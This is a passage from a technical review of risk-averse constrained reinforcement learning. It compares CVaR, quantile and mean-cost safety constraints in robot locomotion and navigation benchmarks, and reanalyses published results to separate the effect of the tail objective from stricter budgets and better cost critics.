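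Ying and colleagues trained ten seeds on each of five MuJoCo tasks that reward fast, steady movement. Their baselines included PG-CMDP, an earlier CVaR algorithm built on a plain policy gradient, which is a simpler way of updating the policy than PPO. The table gives mean returns, with standard deviations across seeds for the two PPO versions:

| Task | Plain policy gradient | PG-CMDP (with CVaR) | PPO | CPPO (with CVaR) |
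|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 13 | 7 | 3,372 ± 301 | 3,515 ± 247 |
| HalfCheetah | 897 | 929 | 3,245 ± 947 | 3,681 ± 1,121 |
| Walker2d | 629 | 597 | 2,946 ± 944 | 3,194 ± 648 |
| Swimmer | 48 | 55 | 122 ± 8 | 183 ± 46 |
| Hopper | 888 | 1,039 | 2,726 ± 886 | 3,145 ± 158 |

CPPO's mean return was 4% to 50% higher than PPO's on every task. Only the Swimmer gain, at about four standard errors, is large compared with the variation between seeds. The other gains are 1.5 standard errors or less. Using PPO instead of a plain policy gradient made far more difference than adding CVaR.

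Ying and colleagues then tested the trained policies on robots with a different body mass, and separately with random noise added to the observations. All the algorithms lost more return as the disturbance grew. CPPO kept a higher return than the others, most clearly on Swimmer and Hopper. The plain policy gradient and PG-CMDP lost little, but their returns were already low before the disturbance.

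These tests measure robustness. They can't show whether CPPO reduces violations, because the tasks have no cost or budget. A constraint on low returns could increase violations where unsafe behaviour earns higher returns. On the velocity tasks, for example, an unconstrained HalfCheetah earns its high return by breaking the speed limit, and CPPO's constraint would not penalise those episodes.

In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) constrain unsafe behaviour with PPO, but they apply CVaR to individual steps. Their constraint covers the worst 30% of the steps the agent takes across all episodes, and discounting gives earlier steps more weight.

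Optimized certainty equivalents are a family of risk measures that each involve an optimisation over one extra number. CVaR belongs to the family:

CVaR_α(v) = min over u of { u + (1/α) E[max(v − u, 0)] }

Here v is the unsafe quantity at one step, such as the robot's speed, and the best u is the value at the edge of the worst fraction. Once u is fixed, the expression is an ordinary average, so the constraint becomes a change to the reward and any standard algorithm can do the training. With a limit c on the CVaR, PPO receives this reward at each step:

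r + λ(c − u − max(v − u, 0)/α)

After each PPO update, the method collects new episodes and moves λ and u by a small step. It needs no distributional safety critic. Lee and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition, solving this Lagrangian problem solves the original constrained problem. They note that earlier work on the CVaR of whole episodes had not established this.

On the navigation tasks, v is a cost of 0 or 1, so the tail constraint reduces to a mean constraint. Suppose a share p of steps has a cost of 1, with p below 30%. The worst 30% of steps then include all of these, and the average cost over that worst 30% is p/0.3. Limiting CVaR_0.3 to c is therefore the same as limiting the mean cost per step to 0.3c. If we ignore discounting, the 90/10 policy from the earlier example has the same p as a policy that incurs a cost of 10 in every episode, so either both satisfy the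 constraint or both violate it.

Lee and colleagues also set c to zero on these tasks. A mean constraint with a budget of zero forbids exactly the same behaviour, so their navigation experiment tests a zero budget more than it tests a tail objective. With that limit the multiplier can only rise, and the penalty grows for as long as the agent incurs any cost. They used the Point robot on level 1 tasks and report means over the last ten episodes:

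| Task | PPO: cost | With constraint: cost | PPO: reward | With constraint: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 0.0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 0.0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 0.0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The constrained agent earned roughly 60% of PPO's reward on Circle and Goal and about 10% on Button. On Push it earned more than PPO, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that a constraint can guide the agent towards the task.

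The PPO baseline had no constraint. Lee and colleagues also compare their zero costs with Ji and colleagues' benchmark, where no PPO-based algorithm reached zero on these tasks. But the benchmark algorithms only had to keep cost within a budget of 25. Lee and colleagues also started every episode from the same initial state, with a small amount of noise in the robot's actions as the only randomness, while the benchmark shuffles the layout each time. Ten episodes is also a small sample. If a quarter of all episodes had some cost, ten in a row without any would still occur about 6% of the time.

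In the velocity tasks, v is the robot's speed, which varies continuously, so CVaR_0.3 differs from the mean. The constraint requires the average speed over the fastest 30% of steps to be no more than the speed limit. A policy can satisfy this and still exceed the limit on almost 30% of its steps, or nearly 300 in a 1,000-step episode, whereas the usual budget allows 25. Lee and colleagues trained agents on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d and recorded their speeds over 100 test episodes. The learned u matched the threshold speed for the fastest 30% of steps, as expected from the theory, and the robots moved more cautiously than under plain PPO. These results are evidence that the method estimates and controls the tail of per-step speeds, but they do not measure how many episodes went over budget.

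### Limits on the spread of episodic cost

Kim and Oh published two trust-region algorithms with a tail constraint in 2022: TRC and its successor OffTRC, which reuses old experience. Trust-region algorithms, such as CPO, keep each new policy close to the last. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, describe OffTRC's constraint and use the same one in their own algorithm, SDAC (safe distributional actor-critic):

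E[C] + k × Std[C] ≤ d, with k = φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α

C is the discounted cost of an episode from its start, and Std is the standard deviation. The coefficient k comes from WCSAC's bell-curve formula and equals 0 for α = 1 and 1.27 for α = 0.25.

WCSAC estimates the risk separately from each state and then averages the estimates. OffTRC and SDAC apply the formula once to the distribution of costs across all episodes, so it includes the differences between starting positions. In the earlier example, where half of the starts cost 0 and half cost 20, WCSAC's average estimate was 10. The mean and standard deviation across episodes are both 10, so with α = 0.5 the trust-region formula gives 18, much closer to the true CVaR_0.5 of 20.

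If costs are normally distributed, the constraint with α = 0.25 keeps at least 90% of episodes within the discounted budget. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, Cantelli's inequality, which uses only the mean and standard deviation, guarantees that at least 62% of episodes stay within it.

A standard deviation also increases when some episodes have unusually low costs, which raises the risk score. Suppose one policy always incurs a cost of 10, and another incurs 10 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest. The second is never worse, but its mean is 9 and its standard deviation is 3, so its score at α = 0.25 is 12.8, compared with 10 for the first. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is not coherent, meaning it lacks some properties expected of a risk measure, and that the constraint may reduce uncertainty rather than risk. They kept it because estimating CVaR itself, with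 an extra variable like CPPO's η, had made training unstable in Kim and Oh's earlier experiments.

SDAC estimates the two statistics with a quantile critic, a network that outputs 25 equally likely values of the future cost for each state and action. The average of these values gives the mean, and the average of their squares gives the mean square. The standard deviation is calculated from those two. The critic predicts the whole distribution, but the constraint uses only the mean and standard deviation.

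Each update then proceeds in three steps:

1. The algorithm adds new episodes to its memory and trains the critics on them.
2. It looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that are close to the current one and satisfy the constraint. Closeness here means a small KL divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities have changed.
3. If no nearby policy satisfies the constraint, it takes a recovery step that reduces cost. When there are several constraints, a single step reduces all the broken ones together and preserves the ones already met.

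Kim and colleagues also changed the critic's training target. The usual one-step target includes any error in the critic's own prediction of costs from the next state onward. Using more observed costs before relying on that prediction reduces this bias but makes the target noisier. SDAC blends targets of every length, multiplying the weight by 0.97 for each extra step, apart from a correction for data gathered by older policies.

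The blend was tested on a toy problem with two states and known random rewards. After 25 rounds, the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions was 2.8 with one-step targets, 0.9 with a factor of 0.9, and 1.1 with a factor of 1.

The robot experiments used Safety Gym's Point and Car robots on Goal and Button tasks, with five seeds, 1,000-step episodes and a cost budget equivalent to 25 per episode. Both tasks differed from the standard versions. In the Goal tasks, the cost depended smoothly on the distance to the nearest hazard. It was about 0.05 at a distance of 0.5 and rose to 0.5 at a distance of 0.2. A robot could therefore exceed the budget without entering a hazard, and the critic received a signal before the robot reached one. In the Button tasks, the cost was 0 or 1, but the layout stayed the same throughout training, and only the robot's starting position and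 the active button changed.

Kim and colleagues compared SDAC with CPO, OffTRC, the quantile version of WCSAC, and CVPO, another expected-cost method. With α = 0.25, SDAC satisfied the constraint on all four tasks. Over the whole of training, it had on average about 44% fewer violations than the second-best algorithm (a factor of 1.78). Its reward ranked in the middle or near the top.

OffTRC and WCSAC also had tail constraints, so the figure of 1.78 does not compare tail constraints with mean constraints. The figure is also a total over training, so it depends on how fast each algorithm learned. Kim and colleagues say that CPO, which does not reuse old data, is less efficient.

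WCSAC earned the most reward on two of the four tasks, but its cost rate hardly changed between α = 1 and α = 0.25. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the way WCSAC averages risk over states, the weakness illustrated by the two kinds of starting position. McCarthy and colleagues, however, found lower costs at lower α with their modified WCSAC, so the problem may depend on the implementation or the task.

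### Limits on a high quantile of cost

A quantile constraint is the most direct way to express the aim of fewer violations, because VaR_α ≤ d holds exactly when at most a fraction α of episodes have a cost above d. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that QCPO (Jung and colleagues, 2022) trains with this kind of constraint and uses an approximate gradient to adjust the policy. However, as the 90/10 policy showed, a limit on VaR does not account for how large the violations are.

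Gao and colleagues developed EVO, which also limits a quantile but estimates it by fitting a curve to the tail. The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for events such as floods. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(excess ≤ x) = 1 − (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

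The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ sets how slowly the tail decays. A few large observations are then enough to estimate quantiles beyond most of the data.

EVO takes the mean cost as its threshold. At each round it collects the costs above the mean, fits ξ and σ to the excesses, and calculates a margin:

q = (σ/ξ) × [(1 − ν/s)^(−ξ) − 1]

Here s is the share of costs above the mean, and ν is how much of that share the margin should cover. The policy update is like CPO's, with the constraint

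mean cost + q ≤ d

Suppose half of all episodes cost more than the mean and the target is the 95th percentile, so s = 0.5 and ν = 0.45. With σ = 5 and ξ = 0.2, the margin is 14.6, and a budget of 25 requires a mean cost of at most 10.4. As ξ approaches zero, the tail becomes thinner, the margin falls to 11.5, and the mean cost can be as high as 13.5.

The published algorithm calculates the margin, q, from existing data before it updates the policy. Each update therefore resembles a CPO step with a smaller budget, d − q, which the algorithm revises each round. A wide tail lowers the permitted mean, but the update does not appear to distinguish between two policies with the same mean cost and different tails. By contrast, CVaR algorithms such as WCSAC and SDAC can lower their estimated risk within an update by making costs more predictable.

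Gao and colleagues' main guarantee also concerns the mean. CPO's approximation can leave the new policy's mean cost above the budget by up to a theoretical bound. Gao and colleagues prove that the mean cost stays within the budget if q is at least as large as this bound. A fixed margin of the same size would give the same guarantee, so the proof supports using a stricter budget as much as modelling the tail.

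Using the mean as the threshold weakens the connection to extreme value theory, which requires a high threshold, because the mean is usually near the middle of the distribution. Still, Gao and colleagues found that the generalized Pareto curve usually matched training data from navigation and velocity tasks better than a bell curve did. They add that it can fit poorly when extreme and normal costs are close together.

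EVO's other choice is to reuse samples from earlier policies to obtain more extreme costs. It multiplies each cost by the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old one's. This correction can give the right mean, but it distorts the tail. For example, a cost of 20 with a ratio of 2 enters the fit as 40, a cost the robot may never have incurred.

They also prove that their quantile estimate has a lower variance than a direct estimate from the same number of samples. In the 95th-percentile example, their formulas give a variance 53% lower. But the tail fit can use only the half of the episodes that exceed the mean, so when both methods have the same number of episodes, the reduction is about 5%, before any benefit from reusing old data.

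Gao and colleagues tested EVO on navigation and velocity tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with six seeds, 10 million training steps and a cost limit of 25. Their main comparison was with CPO, WCSAC, and Sauté and Simmer, two methods that add safety information to the agent's observations. On the navigation tasks, where the initial policy exceeded the limit, EVO's cost quickly fell below it and stayed there. On the velocity tasks, EVO stayed within the limit throughout when the initial policy was safe. WCSAC exceeded the limit on CarCircle1 and HalfCheetah velocity. EVO's return was similar to CPO's and higher than that of WCSAC and Sauté. On PointGoal1, CPO had a higher return than EVO but exceeded the limit.

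The paper describes these results as zero constraint violations, but the plots show average cost during training. A curve that stays below 25 means that average cost stayed within the limit, but some episodes may still have far exceeded it, as they did in Tetteh and Fleming's CPO runs on PointGoal1. EVO's main results therefore show that it controlled average cost better than the baselines, but they do not show how much the worst episodes improved.

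EVO also met other cost limits, from 0 to 35. Gao and colleagues varied how many samples they used to fit the tail. Ten were enough on PointCircle1, but on PointGoal1 EVO met the limit consistently only with more than 20. Their main experiments used 20, which is a small sample for estimating the far tail.

### Experiments that change one component

SDAC's results on Car Button are the closest these papers come to a controlled test of the tail objective. The two versions used the same optimiser, critic and budget, and differed only in α. SDAC's mean cost stayed above the limit with α = 1 but met it with α = 0.25, which also gave the fewest violations and the highest reward of the methods compared. On the other three tasks, the version with α = 1 ended with a cost rate almost exactly at the limit.

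Lowering α also lowers the mean cost that the constraint permits, so the test can't separate the effect of constraining the tail from the effect of a stricter limit on the mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the constraint at α = 0.25 allows a mean of 61% of the budget, or about 15 instead of 25. An algorithm that tends to overshoot its target on a difficult task would then be more likely to finish below 25, even if the shape of the tail didn't matter. Kim and colleagues used one budget for all their Safety Gym runs, so they have no run with a mean constraint of 15 for comparison.

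Other experiments by Kim and colleagues show that the critic and the policy update also affect safety. On Point Goal, they varied the factor that blends longer and shorter targets and kept the constraint fixed. Violations and reward both fell as the targets relied more on observed costs. They attribute the drop in violations to reduced bias in the critic and the drop in reward to noisier targets.

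They also added SDAC's two improvements to OffTRC separately: the quantile critic, and a way of predicting the effect of a policy change from the value of each action, which avoids weighting old data by probability ratios.

| Version, on Point Goal | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| OffTRC with quantile critic only | Settled above the limit | Similar to SDAC |
| OffTRC with new prediction method only | Fell quickly | Lowest |
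| SDAC, with both | Met the limit | High |

In Kim and colleagues' component test, the quantile critic mainly preserved reward, and the new prediction method did more to lower cost. Neither changed the tail constraint. These results conflict with the paper's explanation elsewhere that OffTRC is less safe because it lacks a distributional critic.

SDAC also did well without a tail constraint. Kim and colleagues trained three simulated walking robots, the four-legged Mini-Cheetah and Laikago and the two-legged Cassie, to follow speed commands while staying within limits on body angle, height and step timing. All the algorithms used α = 1, and SDAC had the highest reward and the fewest violations on every robot. It needed 1.93 times fewer training steps than the second-best method to meet all the limits. This result, which the paper's abstract reports beside the figure of 1.78, is due entirely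 to SDAC's optimiser and critics.

WCSAC exceeded the limits in the same experiment and had the lowest reward. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its Lagrange multipliers, which change at the same time as the policy and can destabilise training. Differences between WCSAC and trust-region methods therefore can't be attributed to their tail constraints alone.

EVO's component tests support the same conclusion. When Gao and colleagues replaced the fitted tail quantile with a constant, the agent still met the cost limit but earned less reward. Performance also worsened when they stopped prioritizing extreme samples in experience replay. On the tasks they tested, a constant tightening was enough to control average cost, and estimating the tail let the agent do so while giving up less reward.

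## The rival account: a stricter budget and a better cost critic

The component tests of SDAC and EVO suggest another explanation for the reported gains, in which the shape of the cost distribution matters little. On this account, violations fell because a limit of d is stricter on CVaR than on the mean, and because the new safety critics estimated cost more accurately, which improved enforcement of the limit.

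### A lower mean budget gives the same guarantee

The argument about budgets rests on a short inequality. The mean episodic cost is the integral of the quantile function over all episodes, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

E[C] = ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1

Cost is never negative, so leaving out the episodes below the worst fraction α can only make the integral smaller. By the definition of CVaR, the part that remains equals α × CVaR_α. Therefore:

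E[C] ≥ α × CVaR_α, or equivalently CVaR_α ≤ E[C]/α

A policy with a mean cost of at most αd therefore has a CVaR_α of at most d. With d = 25, a mean budget of 12.5 guarantees CVaR_0.5 ≤ 25, and a mean budget of 2.5 guarantees CVaR_0.1 ≤ 25. The lower mean budget provides every guarantee that the CVaR limit provides, including that at most a fraction α of episodes have a cost above d.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) proves the same inequality and identifies the worst case, in which a share 1 − α of episodes have zero cost and the rest each have cost E[C]/α. The 90/10 policy from the earlier example is one such case. For other policies, a mean budget of αd is stricter than necessary. If a policy's CVaR_α is ρ times its mean, it meets the tail limit whenever its mean is at most d/ρ. The ratio ρ is 1 if every episode has the same cost, and it can't exceed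 1/α.

Tetteh and Fleming measured this ratio for α = 0.1. For SAC-Lagrangian, it ranged from 5.4 to 9.5 on four navigation tasks and from 1.4 to 4.3 on four locomotion tasks. If the ratio stayed constant as the budget fell, which is not guaranteed, lowering the tails to 25 would take a mean budget of about 2.6 to 4.6 for navigation and about 6 to 18 for locomotion.

Keswani and colleagues use the inequality to argue for tail constraints. Suppose the critic's quantile predictions have a root-mean-square error of δ. They prove that limiting the predicted CVaR_α to d keeps the true CVaR_α below d + δ/√α, while limiting the predicted mean to d only keeps it below (d + δ)/α. But this comparison gives both constraints the same budget. If the mean's budget is αd instead, the second bound becomes d + δ/α. For α = 0.1, the two bounds then exceed d by 3.2δ and 10δ, and the gap between them disappears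 as the critic's error approaches zero.

They also prove that a tail constraint always pushes the multiplier up at least as hard as a mean constraint with the same limit. Lowering the mean budget also pushes it up. For the 90/10 policy with d = 25, the multiplier responds to 100 − 25 = 75 under a CVaR_0.1 constraint and to 10 − 25 = −15 under a mean constraint. With a mean budget of 2.5, it responds to 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, a tenth of the CVaR signal, and a higher learning rate for the multiplier would make up the difference.

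### The 2021 results reanalysed

The inequality changes how the original WCSAC experiment looks. The next table takes the StaticEnv results of Yang and colleagues, where the budget was 15, and adds the ratio of tail to mean:

| Agent | Mean cost | CVaR_0.1 | CVaR_0.1 ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (no constraint) | 21.7 | 56.5 | 2.6 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 58.3 | 3.6 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 9.9 |
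| WCSAC-0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 7.5 |
| WCSAC-0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 9.9 |
| WCSAC-0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | 10.2 |

The ratio can't exceed 10, so the value of 10.2 is due to rounding. SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC-0.1 are both at or near this maximum, so almost all their cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes. WCSAC-0.1's mean cost and CVaR_0.1 were both 90% lower than SAC-Lagrangian's, but its remaining cost was just as concentrated. Its mean of 1.4 is slightly below αd = 1.5, and any agent that met a mean budget of 1.5 would have satisfied the same tail limit.

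With α = 0.5, the CVaR and mean-cost constraints are practically identical on this task. Nearly every policy had no cost in at least half its episodes, so CVaR_0.5 was almost exactly twice the mean for every agent in the experiment, including the random policy. The same agents would therefore meet a CVaR_0.5 limit of 15 on complete episodes as would meet a mean limit of 7.5.

The results for α = 0.9 are the hardest to attribute to the tail objective. CVaR_0.1 was 127.5 lower with WCSAC-0.1 than with SAC-Lagrangian, and WCSAC-0.9 achieved 87% of that reduction, even though its constraint covers nine tenths of all episodes. By the inequality, that constraint can be no stricter for complete episodes than a mean budget of 13.5, which is close to SAC-Lagrangian's mean of 14.3. WCSAC-0.9 ended with a mean of 4.2 and a CVaR_0.9 of 4.6, less than a third of its limit.

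Something other than the nominal constraint must have produced most of that drop. The critic may have overestimated the tail, which would have made the limit stricter in practice. For the 90/10 policy, for example, the bell-curve formula gives a CVaR_0.9 of 16, when the true value is 11. Chance is another possible explanation, because SAC-Lagrangian's 141.8 may come from one failed run out of three. If the fall is measured from CPO's 58.3 instead, WCSAC-0.9 achieved 61% of it rather than 87%.

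Yang and colleagues ran no baseline with a budget below 15, so the reanalysis can't show that a lower mean budget would have worked as well. Their experiment didn't test whether SAC-Lagrangian could meet a budget of 1.5 or how much reward it would earn.

### Why the critic matters for a mean constraint

A budget has the intended effect only if the agent's estimate of cost is roughly right. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why SAC-Lagrangian tends to underestimate cost. The policy favours actions with low cost estimates from the safety critic, and some of those estimates are low only because of error.

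Suppose two actions each have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. The errors average zero, but the lower of the two estimates averages 9, because it is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 in the fourth. The critic then uses such estimates as training targets for earlier states, which can turn a small bias into a large one. Off-policy training makes this worse because the stored data come from older policies, so the estimates for the current policy's actions are less accurate.

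Errors in predicted reward do less damage than errors in predicted cost, because the policy can still improve if the critic ranks the actions correctly. But the multiplier depends on the difference between the predicted cost and a fixed limit. If the limit is 25, the true cost is 27 and the predicted cost is 24, the multiplier falls when it should rise.

Wu and colleagues checked this on two tasks. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's prediction. SAC-Lagrangian severely underestimated its cost and often failed to meet its limit. They then trained several cost networks that differed only in their initial weights, and used this estimate instead:

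mean of the predictions + k × standard deviation of the predictions

With k = 2, this was an approximate upper bound on the true cost, and the agent complied better with its limit. The constraint still applied to mean cost.

Wu and colleagues' formula resembles WCSAC's, but its standard deviation measures disagreement between networks, which shrinks as the agent collects more relevant data. The standard deviation in WCSAC measures variation in the cost itself, which remains even with perfect knowledge. Both terms raise the cost estimate, so WCSAC's term could reduce violations simply by offsetting an underestimate of the mean cost.

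Wu and colleagues note that a higher cost estimate also rules out some policies that are in fact safe, and so may reduce reward. Their full algorithm, CAL, therefore adds a quadratic penalty that strengthens when estimated cost is over the limit and weakens when it is under. This steadies the policy, so the networks train on more data from similar behaviour, their estimates begin to converge, and the margin narrows. In tests with six seeds on two tasks, CAL's training costs became steadier and moved closer to the limit.

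*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) also identifies underestimated cost as a key factor in violations during training. Its method, MICE, stores unsafe states the agent has visited and adds a cost when the agent returns to those regions. MICE had significantly fewer violations than the baselines and comparable performance.

Keswani and colleagues point out that WCSAC has the same weakness, since its multiplier depends on the critic's estimate of the tail. Their algorithm, SL-SAC, updates the multiplier from the CVaR of recent completed episodes. They compared it with the quantile version of WCSAC, using five seeds, a cost limit of 25 and α = 0.5 for both. On PointGoal1, SL-SAC had a mean cost of 16.9 and a return of 11.0, compared with 3.2 and 5.5 for WCSAC.

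SL-SAC also trains its reward critics differently, so the multiplier may not explain the whole gap. But the two methods' mean costs differed by a factor of five under the same nominal tail constraint. WCSAC's mean was only a quarter of αd = 12.5, so its low cost on this task can't be due to the stated constraint alone.

### Separating the critic from the objective

Yang and colleagues ran a more direct test in the journal version of WCSAC, training agents with the Gaussian critic and the quantile critic, each at α = 1 and α = 0.5. At α = 1 both agents constrain only the mean cost, and the Gaussian version is the same as SAC-Lagrangian.

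They used Safety Gym's PointGoal1 and CarButton1 tasks, which they call PointGoal and CarButton, with a budget of 25. They trained each agent with ten seeds for 4.5 million steps and ran 1,000 test episodes. The table also includes two of their baselines:

| Agent | PointGoal: return | PointGoal: mean cost | PointGoal: CVaR_0.5 | CarButton: return | CarButton: mean cost | CarButton: CVaR_0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
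| SAC (no constraint) | 28.85 | 62.77 | 71.59 | 21.36 | 201.06 | 247.13 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 17.81 | 24.47 | 30.11 | 0.45 | 26.18 | 35.09 |
| Gaussian critic, α = 1 | 23.08 | 40.39 | 61.19 | 11.45 | 65.03 | 80.86 |
| Gaussian critic, α = 0.5 | 19.50 | 37.23 | 38.29 | 7.06 | 58.51 | 62.97 |
| Quantile critic, α = 1 | 15.46 | 23.41 | 28.74 | 1.40 | 24.02 | 32.34 |
| Quantile critic, α = 0.5 | 9.23 | 20.80 | 22.60 | 0.64 | 15.95 | 20.13 |

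Only the quantile critic with α = 0.5 kept CVaR_0.5 below 25. Comparing the agents in pairs gives the effect of each change and its price in return:

| Change | PointGoal: fall in CVaR_0.5 | PointGoal: fall in return | CarButton: fall in CVaR_0.5 | CarButton: fall in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian to quantile critic, α = 1 | 32.5 | 7.6 | 48.5 | 10.1 |
| Gaussian to quantile critic, α = 0.5 | 15.7 | 10.3 | 42.8 | 6.4 |
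| α = 1 to α = 0.5, Gaussian critic | 22.9 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 4.4 |
| α = 1 to α = 0.5, quantile critic | 6.1 | 6.2 | 12.2 | 0.8 |

Changing the critic and changing the objective each reduced the tail on both tasks. Averaged over the two possible orders of making these changes, the critic accounts for 62% of the total reduction on PointGoal and 75% on CarButton, and the objective accounts for the rest.

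How much return the agent lost under the tail objective depended on the critic. On PointGoal, lowering α with the Gaussian critic reduced return by 0.16 for each unit of CVaR_0.5 removed. With the quantile critic, return fell by about 1.0 per unit, and the agent lost 40% of its return. On CarButton, the quantile agent with α = 1 had a return of only 1.40, compared with 21.36 for unconstrained SAC. It had little return to lose, so the small losses there are less encouraging than they appear.

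The comparison at α = 1 is the strongest evidence for the rival account, because neither agent has a tail objective. With the quantile critic, the mean cost was just within the budget on both tasks. With the Gaussian critic, it was 62% over budget on PointGoal and 160% over on CarButton. The Gaussian agents' multipliers quickly settled at a small value even though their costs were still too high, and Yang and colleagues infer that the algorithm wrongly treated the policy as safe. At α = 1 the error was in the predicted mean, and Wu and colleagues found the same kind of error in SAC-Lagrangian.

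Much of the quantile critic's drop in return therefore came from meeting the budget, which the Gaussian agents did not do. It is less certain that the quantile critic helped by predicting cost more accurately, since Yang and colleagues did not compare its predictions with true costs. They suggest that the critic may also improve exploration and reduce overfitting.

PPO-Lagrangian, an expected-cost baseline that does not reuse old data, gives some further support. On PointGoal, its CVaR_0.5 was half that of the Gaussian agent with α = 1 and nearly equal to that of the quantile agent with α = 1, and its return was 15% higher than the quantile agent's. On CarButton, it was slightly over budget and earned almost no return. Yang and colleagues note that it learned more slowly than the off-policy agents. The PointGoal result may depend on the implementation, because Tetteh and Fleming measured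 a mean cost of 55 for PPO-Lagrangian on the newer version of this task.

Part of the objective's own effect may also come from a lower mean cost. When α falls, costs can shrink by the same proportion in every episode, or they can become more even across episodes. In the first case, CVaR_0.5 falls by the same percentage as the mean. The next table compares that prediction with the actual fall, and includes the journal version of StaticEnv, which had a budget of 8.

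| Task | Critic | Actual fall in CVaR_0.5 | Fall predicted from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | Gaussian | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| StaticEnv | Quantile | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| PointGoal | Gaussian | 22.9 | 4.8 |
| PointGoal | Quantile | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| CarButton | Gaussian | 17.9 | 8.1 |
| CarButton | Quantile | 12.2 | 10.9 |

With the quantile critic, the lower mean accounts for about half of the fall on PointGoal, nearly 90% on CarButton and more than all of it on StaticEnv. With the Gaussian critic, it accounts for at most about half on every task. The Gaussian results therefore favour the tail objective, especially on PointGoal, where CVaR_0.5 fell by 37% and the mean by only 8%.

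That PointGoal result is doubtful, however, and the published figures may contain an error. If the mean cost was 37.23 and the CVaR_0.5 was 38.29, the better half of episodes had an average cost of 36.17, only about 2 less than the worse half, although the layout changed in every episode. At least 92% of episodes must also have exceeded the budget of 25, whereas Yang and colleagues write that this agent was much less likely to produce unsafe trajectories, though it still produced some. McCarthy and colleagues found a CVaR_0.5 of 1.7 times the mean on PointGoal1, using a modified WCSAC with the same α and a smaller budget. The published figures also lack any measure of variation between seeds.

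StaticEnv provides better evidence for the tail objective, because changing the objective there reduced tail cost more than changing the critic did, with a smaller loss of return. The Gaussian agent with α = 1 had a mean cost of 8.04, almost exactly its budget, so a better critic had little error to correct. Lowering α to 0.5 reduced CVaR_0.5 from 13.4 to 7.3, within the limit of 8, and return only from 0.75 to 0.66. Switching to the quantile critic at α = 1 reduced CVaR_0.5 to 9.6 and return to 0.46.

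Two other experiments varied the objective but kept a quantile critic. Keswani and colleagues trained SL-SAC with α = 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.2. Average cost during training fell as α fell, and returns remained competitive. At α = 1, the cost often fluctuated around the limit or exceeded it. The objective therefore affects safety even when the critic is fixed. However, they plotted average cost, which a lower limit on mean cost would also reduce.

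In three-seed tests on HalfCheetah and Hopper, Tetteh and Fleming replaced the CVaR penalty in their algorithm with a mean-cost penalty. Every policy still had a CVaR_0.1 within 25, and the mean return on Hopper was higher (1,246 versus 877). The weight on cost was fixed in advance, so this experiment compares penalties rather than budgets. However, some of their single-seed Lagrangian agents with lower mean budgets also had safe tail costs on these tasks.

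### When a lower mean budget can't replace a tail limit

Supporters of tail constraints can accept the inequality and still object to using αd as the budget. A CVaR limit penalises costs that vary widely between episodes, whereas a uniform cut in the mean also forbids policies with steady, moderate costs. Suppose d = 25, α = 0.1 and an agent can choose among three policies:

| Policy | Episodic cost | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR_0.1 |
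|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20 in every episode | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Risky | 0 in 95% of episodes, 200 in 5% | 12 | 10 | 100 |
| Timid | 2 in every episode | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A mean limit of 25 allows all three, so the agent chooses Risky, which has the highest reward. A CVaR_0.1 limit of 25 excludes Risky, so the agent chooses Steady. The mean budget that guarantees the same tail limit is 2.5, which allows only Timid, whose reward is 60% lower than Steady's. No mean budget leads the agent to choose Steady, because the budget would have to be at least 20 to allow Steady and below 10 to exclude Risky.

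Letting the agent pick a policy at random for each episode changes little. Under the CVaR limit, the best mixture uses Risky in about one episode in 18 and Steady in the rest. Under a mean budget of 5, the best mixture uses Risky in 37.5% of episodes and Timid in the rest. This second mixture has a CVaR_0.1 of 39 and earns less reward than Steady. GuardedMaze, the grid task with a guarded shortcut, has a similar structure when the guard is rare.

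In the 2021 robot experiment, SAC-Lagrangian had a lower mean cost than CPO (14.3 against 16.3), but its CVaR_0.1 was 2.4 times as high. SAC-Lagrangian therefore meets a mean limit of 15 and CPO does not, although CPO had the safer tail. Both had a CVaR_0.1 far above 15, and SAC-Lagrangian's higher value may come from a failed run.

The journal results also show that a mean-cost budget of αd can be too strict. The quantile agent with α = 0.5 met its CVaR limit on all three tasks, even though its mean costs were 28% to 66% above αd. On PointGoal, for example, its mean cost was 20.8, while αd was 12.5.

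A mean budget between αd and d might still have worked. On PointGoal, the quantile agent with α = 1 had a CVaR_0.5 of 1.23 times its mean. If that ratio held, a mean budget of about 20 would bring CVaR_0.5 down to 25, and the agent trained on CVaR_0.5 ended with a mean close to 20. Yang and colleagues did not train an agent with that budget. A designer would have to find it by trial and error, because the ratio depends on the task and the trained policy. With a CVaR limit, the designer can set the tail requirement directly.

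## Whether tail constraints help at equal return

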